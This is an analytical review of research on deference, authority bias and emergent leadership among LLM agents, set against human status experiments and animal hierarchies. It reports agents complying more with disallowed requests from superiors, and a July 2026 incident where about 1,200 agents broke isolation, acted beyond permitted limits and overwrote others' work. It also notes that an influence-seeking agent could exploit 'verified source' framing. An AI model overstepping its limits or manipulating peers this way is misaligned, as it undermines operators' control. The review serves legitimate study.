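Barkett took the design for the senior and junior copies of GPT-4.1-nano from an experiment that the sociologists Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch published in 1972. The experiment belongs to expectation states theory, which tries to explain why people who start a shared task as equals soon differ in how much they speak and influence the group. These differences tend to follow gender, race and occupation, even when these are irrelevant to the task. According to the theory, group members form expectations about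 how useful each person's contributions will be. People who are expected to contribute more get more chances to speak and a more favorable hearing, so they have more influence, which seems to confirm the expectation. This status is closer to prestige than to dominance because nobody makes threats, though the group may be wrong about who has the skill.

Berger and colleagues studied pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel, who sat apart, and led each person to believe that one member of the pair was an officer. Both then judged whether each rectangle in a series contained more black or white, a task with no clear answer. On each trial they made a choice, learned their partner's choice and chose again. People who thought their partner outranked them gave up their own choice more often, although military rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

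Barkett's labels, by contrast, described skill at the task itself and told the copies how much weight each one's judgement should carry. The second feature seems to have mattered most. In a pilot that gave only credentials and experience, the gap in deference between the two copies was 6 percentage points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.23). The 35-point gap in the main experiment appeared only after Barkett named one copy as team leader and said whose judgement took precedence. Barkett concludes that these models respond mainly to instructions about rank and much less to social signals. If so, the result is weak evidence for the text account, because a model that had learned only to follow instructions would defer in the same way.

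### Whether ability outweighs a label

Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with an older and weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and concluded that differences in capability dominate status labels. The percentages show how often each model moved its rating towards its partner's:

| Pair | Labels | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
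| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

(Barkett describes a plan for 50 trials per condition but reports 497 to 499. The percentages don't depend on which figure was intended.)

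When their labels were equal, GPT-3.5-turbo and its partner deferred almost equally often (77.9% and 75.7%). If ability mainly determined deference, the weaker model should have deferred more. Barkett tested for an effect of capability by comparing GPT-3.5-turbo's rate with the 44.1% of a GPT-4.1-nano copy in a different pair, rather than with its own partner's rate. Barkett suggests that the models had some implicit sense of which was more capable, but each saw only a single number from its partner and any credentials Barkett had invented.

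A simpler explanation is that different models disagree more often. Barkett measured deference as a share of all trials, including those in which both models gave the same rating and neither could defer, whereas Berger and colleagues counted only disagreements.

Barkett's confidence intervals support this explanation. For identical copies with equal labels, the gap in deference was 1.6 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.0. If each copy had moved independently of the other, the interval would have been about 12 points wide. The reported interval could be this narrow only if the copies nearly always moved in the same trials, with just one of them moving in about 2% of trials. The likely reason is that both compromised by moving towards each other whenever their ratings differed. Identical copies would then have disagreed in about 45% of trials and the two different models in nearly 80%,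 which would account for the different models' higher deference without any difference in readiness to yield.

The same calculation suggests that the junior copy gave way in nearly every disagreement, as copies with equal labels did, while the senior copy gave way in about four out of ten. So the "senior" label made the difference, leading GPT-4.1-nano to give way less often. The same label had little effect on GPT-3.5-turbo, which changed its rating in 74.1% of trials as the senior and 77.9% as an equal. This is why reversing the labels did not produce a reversed hierarchy. Counting only the trials in which the first ratings differed would test this interpretation directly.

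Barkett also points out that the models had almost certainly trained on accounts of Berger's experiment, so they might be repeating a published finding about people rather than showing habits picked up from ordinary conversation.

### Principals, bishops and head chefs

Rank can affect a longer conversation in more ways than it can affect a single rating. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models act out conversations between 14 pairs of unequal roles, such as principal and teacher, bishop and priest, or head chef and sous chef. Each agent also had a short biography, and human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs of biographies they were shown.

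In one experiment, one of two agents tried to change the other's view on a question such as whether nuclear power is safe. Each conversation opened with two turns from a real human exchange, and the models wrote the rest. Another model, GPT-5, then judged whether the persuasion had worked, and human annotators agreed with its verdicts about 80% of the time. With all six models, persuasion succeeded more often when the persuader had the higher rank. The gap ranged from 1.6 percentage points for the larger Llama model to 6.4 for Phi-3. With Qwen 2.5 7B, low-ranking persuaders succeeded in 25.0% of conversations and high-ranking ones in 30.9%.

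These gaps may not come from deference. The same model played both parts, and it may have argued more forcefully as a principal than as a teacher, so the teacher could have been yielding to a better argument rather than to rank. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the persuader's words the same and change only the job title.

In another experiment, one agent asked the other for something that models should refuse, such as a dirty joke. Agents complied more often when the request came from a superior, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. The gap was largest for GPT-4.1, which complied with 9.8% of requests from superiors and 6.1% of those from subordinates. This is better evidence of deference to rank itself, because a principal knows no more than a teacher about whether a request is harmful.

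Larger models showed smaller gaps in persuasion. The gap fell from 6.1 points to 1.6 in the Llama family and from 4.7 to 1.8 in the Qwen family. The trend for harmful requests is less certain. Vijjini and colleagues report a gap of 2.1 points for the larger Llama model in their main results but 1.1 in their comparison of sizes. The smaller model's gap was 2.0, so only the 1.1 figure shows a smaller gap in the larger model.

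A prompt could also shrink the gaps. When Vijjini and colleagues described authority bias to GPT-5 and asked it to show none, its persuasion gap fell from 2.5 points to 0.2. But success rates fell below 2% for both ranks, so the instruction seems to have made the agents harder for anyone to persuade rather than impartial.

Rank also affected the agents' style. High-ranking speakers in GPT-4.1's conversations used "we" and "our" more and "I" and "my" less, as leaders do in human groups. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports that low-ranking agents also matched their partner's wording more, but the study found only a slight difference that was not statistically significant.

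Vijjini told Science News that models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation". To find the source of the effects, Vijjini and colleagues compared two models before and after preference training, which followed training on example answers. The persuasion gap hardly changed, going from 3.4 to 3.8 points in Mistral 7B and from 2.7 to 2.9 in OLMo 32B. They infer that the effect comes mainly from pretraining and the context of the conversation. The comparison rules out preference training as the main source in these two models, but training on example answers could also have produced the effect. Only a test of base models, which have had no post-training, could separate its influence from that of pretraining.

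### What base models already know

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 versions of open models from five families. Each model was given multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence in which someone claimed that a particular answer was right. The speaker could be the user, a professor who specialises in the topic, or a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time".

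The researchers measured how strongly a claim pushes a model separately from how firmly the model held its answer. A model's lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its own answer's probability to the suggested answer's probability. The push is the amount by which the claim reduces that lead. Suppose a model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of 1.1. A claim with a push of 1.5 makes it change its answer. If it had started with 90% and 3%, a lead of 3.4, the same push would have left a lead of 1.9, and the model would have kept its answer.

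This distinction matters because post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than base models when a claim accompanied the question, even though the claims pushed them at least as hard. Someone who counted only changed answers could conclude that post-training had made the models less deferential.

Yao and colleagues found that base models already ranked speakers. They made ten comparisons between speakers, such as a professor and an unreliable stranger, on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, a base model and the released model trained from it favored the same speaker. This is good evidence that models learn during pretraining to give some speakers' claims more weight than others'.

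The differences in base models were small, though. A claim by the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as merely mentioning the answer. When a professor made the claim, the odds of the suggested answer were about 2.7 times as high as after a mere mention. Post-training increased this ratio to between 7 and 55 in three of the model families, but changed it little in the Llama models. So the models learned the ranking of speakers from text, but how strongly it affected their answers depended largely on the developer's post-training.

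The tendency to give way in conversation, by contrast, came mainly from post-training. When a model answered correctly, Yao and colleagues replied that they didn't think that was right, without giving a reason or an alternative. Base models mostly kept their answers. Post-trained models dropped more than half of the answers they held loosely and 6% to 52% of those they held most firmly. The tendency was already present after training on example answers. Later preference training reduced it in one model family and increased it in another.

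This second kind of deference is due to the user's position in the conversation, since the user gave no title or evidence with the objection. It may matter for teams of agents, because developers often pass one agent's messages to another in the same form as a user's. An agent might then yield to a teammate simply because post-training taught it to yield to users.

Other researchers have found more deference in base models. Rifo Genadi and colleagues reported in 2026 that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged. Base models are not trained to converse, and researchers set up these conversations in different ways, which could explain part of the conflict between findings. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 deferred more to wrong claims backed by several authorities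 than any of the five models tested did to wrong claims from a single authority. Recent pretraining data may also include conversations with chatbots, so base models may not reflect human writing alone.

### Experts, users and verified sources

Studies of newer models confirm that they give weight to authority, but more to some authorities than to others. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on trivia questions that they had answered correctly. A note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" changed between 45% and 88% of the answers in seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, but not in Gemini-3.1-Pro. Among the five open models, a hedged suggestion always had the least effect and the verified source the most. In most of the models, a user who claimed to be an expert had less influence than the verified source, even when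 both gave the same wrong answer.

Kumar and Chopra then looked for the cause inside the open models. They measured how a model's internal activity changed when a source endorsed a wrong answer, and how it changed when a user did. Then they removed one of these changes while the model was answering:

| Removed from Qwen3.5 | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
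|---|---|---|
| Activity linked to the source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Activity linked to the user | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |

Two other models showed a similar pattern. These models therefore do not seem to have a single mechanism for deferring to whoever has more authority, and training a model to resist pressure from users may leave it just as likely to accept claims from a source that describes itself as verified.

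*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models generally yield more to users who claim more expertise. In GPT-5.4, the claim of expertise changed only how steeply yielding rose with the model's uncertainty, while in Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B it raised yielding in general. GPT-5.4's pattern is closer to sensible reliance on experts, since advice is most useful to someone who doesn't know the answer.

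Nearly all these cues concern expertise or reliability, whereas Berger and colleagues used a rank unrelated to the task. A model that believes a specialist professor may be treating the title as evidence, as a person would. An experimenter could isolate rank by attributing the answer to a general or a duke on a question where neither has special knowledge.

Findings about human titles may also overstate how much agents defer to one another. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compared beliefs attributed to human experts, friends and other language models, and found that human experts had the most influence. A model might therefore give less weight to an agent called an expert than to a person with the same title.

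### Guards, prisoners and hidden managers

Some experimenters give one agent open power over another. *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on the still controversial Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners until the guards' abuse ended the study. One language model agent played a guard and another played a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. Six models produced 2,400 conversations, of which the researchers analysed 1,600.

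In an earlier version of their paper, which tested five models, Campedelli and colleagues found that prisoners played by Llama 3 obtained yard time in 65% of conversations but escaped in only 3%. In 91% of the conversations where escape was the goal, they never tried to persuade the guard. Guards were nearly always more hostile than prisoners. Telling the guard to be abusive raised the share of toxic messages by about 25 percentage points compared with giving it no personality, and telling it to be respectful lowered the share by about 12. Agents showed some hostility even when the prompt gave them only their roles.

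Role-play explains the guards' behavior better than the idea that power corrupted them. A peaceful prisoner did not make an abusive guard less hostile, and one agent's hostility seldom predicted the other's next message. A guard defending its position would have more reason to respond to what the prisoner did. Two of the five models often failed to stay in their roles. Conversations between Mistral 2 agents failed 90.5% of the time, sometimes because the prisoner began speaking as the guard. Unlike a chimpanzee, which does not confuse itself with its rival, a language model can write either character's lines, so it has a rank only while it keeps to one of them.

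Mentioning the Stanford experiment in the prompt made little difference. This does not rule out imitation, since human writing describes many cruel guards and the word "guard" may be enough to make a model imitate them.

Leaders can also behave differently depending on whether others know that they lead. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) describes 365 runs in which five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were put into groups with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. The groups either discussed escalating demands from the system that ran their imaginary living quarters or reviewed a software plan with planted errors. In discussions with strict ethical instructions, visible leaders wrote on average 195 more words in public than their team members, while hidden orchestrators wrote 162 fewer and more often wrote private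 notes.

The visible leaders fit expectation states theory, in which people of higher standing speak more, but they had been prompted to give instructions and make the final decisions. The hidden orchestrators had been told that members could not directly see their statements, which gave them a good reason to say less. Fukui interprets the private notes, together with counts of certain keywords, as "dissociation". The measure has no proven connection with any inner state, and Fukui collected part of the data before registering the hypotheses. Every team that reviewed a plan with planted errors found at least one of them, so the experiment could not show whether hierarchy affected the quality of the work.

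### Why deference is not ambition

There is strong evidence that language models defer to assigned authority, although the size of the effect varies greatly with the model and the cue. At least part of this deference comes from pretraining, since base models already give more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. No one has tested whether base models also defer to an official position that implies no expertise. The post-trained models' compliance with harmful requests suggests that they defer to such positions to a small degree.

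Like Barkett's experiment, the others did not measure status-seeking, because none gave an agent a rank that it could win or lose by its own actions. Vijjini's teachers could not become principals. Campedelli's prisoners wanted yard time or freedom, and the guards' prompt told them to maintain control, so a guard that did so was following its instructions. Fukui chose the leaders in advance. In the studies of authority bias, the model only answered questions, and its own standing was never at stake. An agent that wanted to rise and an agent with no interest in rank could have produced the same results in any of them. (Whether agents take charge when nobody has assigned them a rank requires a different kind of experiment.)

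These prompts specified trainees, teachers and prisoners, and post-training had already made the models more likely to defer. Their deference therefore doesn't show that they failed to learn ambition from the same texts, which also include many scheming courtiers.

The results suggest that an agent that wanted influence might gain more by having others treat its messages as verified facts than by becoming their manager. A higher office raised persuasion or compliance by a few percentage points for Vijjini's agents, whereas the words "verified source" led most of Kumar and Chopra's models to abandon about half or more of their correct answers. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

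## Which agents lead when none is given a rank

The prompts in those experiments set the agents' ranks in advance. To find out whether agents compete for position, researchers have to start them as equals and see which ones, if any, take charge. An agent could take charge without being dominant, just as the excluded guineafowl led their flocks away from food. An agent would look dominant if it threatened the others, used a scarce resource before they could, or resisted being replaced, and if rivals also challenged it for its position.

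### How often one agent takes charge

Wang and colleagues searched their 707 runs for posts in which one agent told a named teammate what to do. Eight or more such instructions appeared in 149 runs, or 21%. The most directive agent typically wrote only about a third of a run's instructions, so in most of these teams several agents directed one another. One agent gave most of the instructions from beginning to end in just five runs. (The counts are approximate, because the researchers found the instructions by searching for particular words.)

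All five were small teams working on the groundwater problem, and they make up about 5% of the runs on that problem. Scarce chances to submit can't fully explain why such leaders appeared only there, because agents on several other tasks also had to wait two minutes between submissions. Another possible reason is that a groundwater answer consists of only nine numbers, so an agent can give a teammate an exact next step in one line, which would be harder with a mathematical proof.

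In 86% of the groundwater teams, agents tried to avoid duplicate work without a leader by making a habit of announcing which nine numbers they were about to try. Once one agent began, 88% of its teammates followed. In two runs where the researchers could match announcements to submissions, 43% of announcements named an untried set that the agent then tried within two minutes, but a third named a set that a teammate had already tried.

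Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reports "spontaneous hierarchy formation" in much larger groups. The experiments covered more than 25,000 tasks and up to 256 agents. In the arrangement that worked best, agents took turns in a fixed order. Each read the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or sat out. "Hierarchy depth" rose from 1 to 2 as groups grew from 4 to 64 agents, which Dochkina interprets as at most two layers of management.

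Depth in this study is the longest chain of agents that depend on one another. An agent can depend on another without taking orders from it, as when one agent draws up a schedule using a budget that another wrote. Depth was greatest for the hardest tasks, at 1.56 compared with 1.22 for the simplest, as one would expect if it reflects how the parts of a task depend on one another. In another set-up, where agents received subtasks that matched their skills, depth stayed at 1 however large the group was.

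Dochkina's agents gave up prominence easily. Those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to sit out 8.6% of the time, though they faced no penalty for it. When Dochkina removed a "hub" agent from a group of 32, the quality of the group's work recovered within one round. This suggests the group did not need that agent, but the agent had no chance to resist its removal. Every agent in that test was linked to every other, so it is unclear what made one of them a hub.

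Groups with an appointed coordinator scored lower on quality in Dochkina's experiments (0.767) than groups that took turns (0.875). In Wang and colleagues' study, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4 on the groundwater problem, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. These results do not prove that authority itself is harmful, because workers with a manager in both studies also could not read one another's results, which may account for much of the difference.

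### Talkative models and identical copies

El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, counted attempts to lead in groups of different models. Seven models discussed a fictional project in a group chat, usually the launch of a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The prompt gave each agent only its own nickname and those of the others. Two other models classified 13,786 messages from 208 runs, counting a message as leadership if it assigned a task to another agent by name.

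Some models assigned tasks more often than others, and the differences were too large to be due to chance. Agents that worked alone never assigned tasks, which El Kandoussi presents as evidence that such behaviour arises from interaction. For leadership this is true almost by definition, because a lone agent has nobody to assign tasks to.

El Kandoussi described each agent by how often it showed five habits, including leadership and agreement, and measured how similar the agents' profiles were. A score of 1 means two agents showed the habits in the same proportions. The average was 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of one Llama model, so much of the variety in the mixed groups seems to come from differences between the models. That variety is closer to the chimpanzee personality trait called Dominance than to rank.

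Revealing the models' real names made the profiles more alike, at 0.77, and led agents to assign fewer tasks. El Kandoussi found that no model gained dominance, even though some of the names included the model's size and agents could have deferred to the largest.

In most groups, one member was a discontinued model that returned only error messages. Across the 21 standard runs, the other agents mentioned its failure in 13 messages. In eight of these the sender only noted the failure, in two it took over the failed model's work, and in three it assigned that work to another agent. No agent competed to replace the failed model, but there was little to gain because the project was fictional. No agent could carry out an instruction or benefit from giving one, and El Kandoussi did not measure whether agents complied with instructions.

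### Five hours under agent 2

Agent 2, the leader in Wang and colleagues' groundwater team, had followers. It began coordinating about an hour and a half into a twelve-hour run, soon after agent 4's discovery, and continued for about five hours. All five members were copies of the same model with the same instructions, so differences in model or instructions can't explain why agent 2 led.

The team was improving its answer in small steps, and agent 2's main method was to organize them as a relay. It listed the next steps in order, assigned each to a named teammate, and rewrote the list whenever a result changed what needed to be done next. The other agents cited its posts as their plans. In one case the researchers checked against the logs, agent 3 opened a post containing its assignment, announced that it was starting, and submitted the assigned numbers about three minutes after opening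 the post.

Agent 2 could not enforce any of this. Its teammates controlled their own turns and could have ignored every instruction, losing only the benefit of the plan.

This case comes closest to dominance in priority of access, because agent 2 twice took over the most promising line of search while agent 4 waited. But agent 4 did not lose its turns. It said that while it waited it would resubmit each new best answer so that the answer would count as its own record too, whereas a low-ranking monkey cannot also have the food that another monkey eats. Agent 4's rate of submission had almost recovered by the seventh hour.

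No other agent challenged agent 2 for its position. Agent 1 disagreed with agent 2 about how one of the nine numbers affected the score, but withdrew its theory after a test contradicted it and wrote that agent 2's plan had been right. This is closer to prestige than to dominance, since agent 1 deferred to a plan that had proved correct.

There is also no sign that agent 2 tried to keep its position. The team's best score was 60.3 when agent 2 took charge and 67.9 when it last posted. The score then rose to 73.05 without agent 2, so the team did not need it to keep improving.

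### How a small lead can spread

Experiments on how language models agree on words suggest how a small difference between the five agents could grow until one of them wrote more than half of the instructions, even if they all started as copies.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random within groups of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered only their last five meetings, and the prompt did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models, whole groups still settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds.

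A group could favour one letter even when its members had started with no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, new agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, about what chance would give, but by their third meeting they chose it 56% of the time. This happened because they reacted differently to the same experience when the letters were swapped. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, went on to choose M 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped, an agent went on to choose Q only 45% of the time. Once M was slightly ahead, choosing it succeeded more often, and agents nearly always kept a letter that had succeeded.

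Luck matters less in larger groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that in small groups a word with a small early lead soon fills most agents' memories, so similar groups can end up with different words. Above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement chooses the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. In one case, agents that individually preferred one word settled on the other in groups of six or more.

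These experiments are about words, and everyone who adopts a shared word gains equally. But a habit of following a particular agent could spread in a similar way. Suppose teammates have followed agent A's plans six times and agent B's four times. If the chance of following each agent next is proportional to these numbers, A's chance is 60%, and its share does not tend to grow. If having been followed before counts for more, so that the chances are proportional to the squares of the numbers, A's chance is 36/(36 + 16), or 69%. Its share will then tend to rise until teammates follow its plans nearly every time, even if neither agent wants to lead.

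Luck may therefore decide whether a small team of copies has a leader, and which copy it is. In a large group, a slight preference shared by the agents might decide who leads every time. For example, agents might be a little more likely to follow one called agent 0 or agent 1, because people often give the first number to whoever is in charge. An experimenter could test for this by shuffling the names between runs.

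Agents that persist in one choice can also change what a group does. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a different letter from the one the group had settled on. The share needed to get everyone else to switch ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% came from groups of 48, so a single agent was enough. That agent had no rank and could not punish the others, who switched because they gained by matching it.

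### A coordinator among 1,200 agents

OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 of its agents apart, but in July 2026 they made contact and organised themselves, acting outside their permitted limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' social structure in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those sent while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originally came from the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to nearly half. Other agents coordinated other projects, one of them after making a discovery that many agents wanted to build on.

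The coordinator took over from an earlier agent with the same task. That agent had started the collaboration, and it willingly handed over its notes because the newcomer could keep working for much longer. A male chimpanzee rarely gives up his position so easily. In another case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped replying and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. When the absent agent returned, it thanked the teammate for taking over and left the file alone.

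Cooperation was not always so smooth. Some agents ignored requests to wait or overwrote others' work, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. Dominance relationships would be expected to appear in conflicts like these over the use of shared resources, but isolated clashes are not enough to establish one.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but could produce information useful to the rest. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little working time left. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the first agent's chances were already poor and that the result could help hundreds. The reluctant agent had earlier reasoned that "We should obey collective", and it apparently went ahead. The agent pressing it had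 appealed to the common good rather than threatened it, and the reluctant agent deferred to the group more than to a superior.

In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) compares the incident with how people organise themselves after disasters. Simon calls the result an emergent hierarchy but means only temporary delegation, "not a stable rank, an enforceable command, or control over resources". This fairly describes leadership without dominance. Some agents declined to join, and one abandoned a plan after another objected, though such objections seldom changed what the group did.

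Training may explain much of this helpfulness. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain settings, but the investigators did not examine how that training affected the agents in the incident. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that these AI readers may have exaggerated how well coordinated the group was. The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident.

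### Animals that lead without dominating

Pigeons are a clear example of leadership being separate from dominance. In 2013 Máté Nagy and colleagues filmed pigeons competing for food on the ground and tracked the same birds in flight. They found one hierarchy on the ground, where some birds regularly pushed others aside, and another in the air, where some birds turned first and others copied them. A bird's position in one hierarchy did not predict its position in the other.

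Benjamin Pettit and colleagues found in 2015 that pigeons that flew faster alone tended to lead when they flew in a flock. A fast bird ends up in front, and those behind follow it, whether or not it wants to lead. Similarly, if an agent posts a workable plan on a forum a few minutes before its teammates do, they may adopt it.

Among baboons, whether dominant animals lead can depend on what they gain by leading. Ariana Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues put GPS collars on most of a troop of olive baboons in Kenya and reported in 2015 that dominant animals were no more likely than others to attract followers. Baboons tended to go where several others were already heading. But in 2008, Andrew King and colleagues had found that dominant male chacma baboons in Namibia led their groups to experimental food patches that the males could largely keep for themselves. Many followers got little or nothing,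 and those with close social ties to the dominant male followed him most closely.

In Namibia, then, the dominant male benefited from leading because he could monopolise what he led the group to. Agent 2 had no such advantage, because whatever its team found was available to everyone.

### Why a common aim leaves little to fight over

Suppose five agents each have one turn and five possible experiments to choose from. If they choose at random, they will try 5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 3.4, different experiments on average and waste the other turns on duplicates. A plan that gives each agent a different experiment covers all five. Every agent gains from such a plan, no matter who writes it. An agent is therefore better off yielding to a teammate's plan than insisting on its own and causing a duplicate.

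In the Hawk–Dove game, by contrast, each animal wants the other to yield. Agents that share all their results have no such conflict. They may still disagree about which plan is best, as agents 1 and 2 did, but they can settle that by testing the plans.

The groundwater agents may not have fully shared an aim. Wang and colleagues scored each team by its best submission, but the standard instructions told each agent that its own best submission was its final score. An agent could therefore have kept a discovery to itself or resented waiting while a teammate searched. But the instructions didn't reward beating a teammate, and copying removed most of the remaining conflict. In 61% of groundwater teams, agents regularly resubmitted teammates' solutions so that these counted as their own records. One agent can use a discovery without leaving less for the others, unlike an animal feeding on a carcass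 or a fig tree.

The agents in the July incident had a similar reason to cooperate. Many had concluded that they could not complete their tasks in the intended way, and information that helped one could help hundreds. An agent with almost no chance of success had little to lose by taking a risk for the others, but this does not explain why it would help when it gained nothing itself. Explaining that requires something like a learned habit of collaboration, from training or from human text.

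Coordinators gained little from the role in either group. Agent 2 got no extra turns or points for organising the relay, and the coordinator in the July incident is not known to have received anything the others lacked. An agent that wanted status only for its benefits would have had no reason to compete for either position. The calm changes of coordinator are therefore weak evidence about what agents would do if leading were rewarded.

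A small change to the groundwater task would give agent 4 a reason to contest the authority to tell a teammate to hold. Suppose only the first agent to submit an answer got credit for it, and the promising line of search was worth 4 points and the alternative 1. Agent 4 would then score 3 points less each time it stood aside for agent 2.

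## Predicting where trained agents will compete for rank, and testing why

Giving credit only to the first agent to submit an answer would set agent 4 against agent 2. Whether ranks would form depends on the other conditions that produce them in animals: a resource that one individual can keep from the rest, repeated meetings, a way to recognise rivals, fights whose harms outweigh their gains, and no easy way to leave. Many agents also work in front of people or other agents who reward status itself, for example with ratings.

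### When LLM agents meet the conditions

An agent can monopolise computing time, money, a turn to submit or the right to edit a file, but seldom a discovery it has posted, because other agents can copy it freely. A resource that can be monopolised can lead to ranks only if one agent can win it from another, and business software often prevents that. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) describes a product that lets a company allow an agent to draft emails but not send them. A person grants the permission, so an agent cannot gain it by making another agent back down.

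Interests conflict when agents have separate scores, budgets or owners, and one agent's gain is another's loss. The review *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) reports that LLM agents compete when resources are short or their assigned goals clash. In one simulated market it describes, early success led to more success until the winners took most of the trade.

The loser of a conflict between AI agents often loses too little for ranks to form. In the Hawk–Dove example, where an injury took 10 off an animal's payoff, the animal needed a better than 71% chance of winning before it should fight a determined rival. If a failed attempt to take over a file takes only 0.1 off an agent's payoff, that threshold falls to about 2%. Both agents should then fight over the file every time instead of settling who yields. A designer who penalises such clashes may get fewer of them and clearer ranks.

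Repeated meetings matter only if agents remember them. A language model normally starts each session with no record of the last one. In *Agent memory*, Rijo (2026) defines agent memory as storage that keeps facts, preferences and past actions across sessions. Salesforce's version is meant to pass on what customers reveal. In Dotson's example, a marketing agent can use what a customer told a sales agent about plans to expand into Europe. Such storage could also record which agent gave way in an earlier meeting.

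Agents from different companies also need a way to recognise one another. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes proving an agent's identity and reputation on a platform other than the one where it was created as an unsolved problem. The ERC-8004 protocol is meant to solve this with public blockchain registers of agents' identities and customer ratings. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file that listed a working service. The researchers flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. The median cost of forging or ruining a reputation was less than six cents.

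Owners can also transfer a registered identity to someone else. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) therefore distinguishes an agent's protocol identity, its lasting entry in the register, from its economic identity, roughly the party that gains or loses from the agent's conduct. It notes that ERC-8004 supplies only the protocol identity. An agent that has learned to yield to a certain name might keep yielding after a different agent takes over that name, as the experienced agents did in Rachum and colleagues' game.

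Other systems make standing harder to keep. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents a platform where agents look up other agents' opinions of a tool or service before using it and add a rating afterwards. Old ratings gradually lose weight, so early good ratings don't keep a service's standing high for long.

### Votes that agents ignored

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows what can happen when agents have memories, names and a public measure of standing. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna et al., 2026) studied its first twelve days. It measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member has everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. Accounts that joined early collected far more upvotes, but they also had more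 time to collect them.

Those figures suggest a steep hierarchy, but the same agents did not stay at the top. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) ranked agents each day by how much attention they received from others who were themselves receiving attention. The few agents that stood out changed from day to day. Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only one post drew valid recommendations, and those were inconsistent. The findings are compatible because a few posts can collect nearly all the votes each day even if different agents write them. Many accounts also had little chance to build a position because the median account was visibly active for less than two and a half minutes.

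Li, Li and Zhou then tested whether agents sought approval. They checked whether each batch of an agent's posts was closer in meaning to the posts with the most votes in its previous batch than to those with the fewest. The agents moved no more towards their popular posts than expected by chance. People on social media often chase approval, so under a simple version of the text account, agents that had learned from their writing should do the same. The incentive account explains the result more easily if, as seems likely, upvotes brought these agents nothing they needed. The evidence is imperfect because Moltbook did not reliably check whether a user was an agent or a person.

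### Copies, erased memories and borrowed goals

AI agents may work beside exact copies of themselves, a situation with no close equivalent in most animals. The nearest animal case is the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose daughters are genetically identical to their mother. *Kin Recognition in a Clonal Fish, Poecilia formosa* explains that theories of kin selection predict the most cooperation among such close relatives. If a molly counted her clone's payoff fully as her own, letting the clone take food would be as good as taking it herself.

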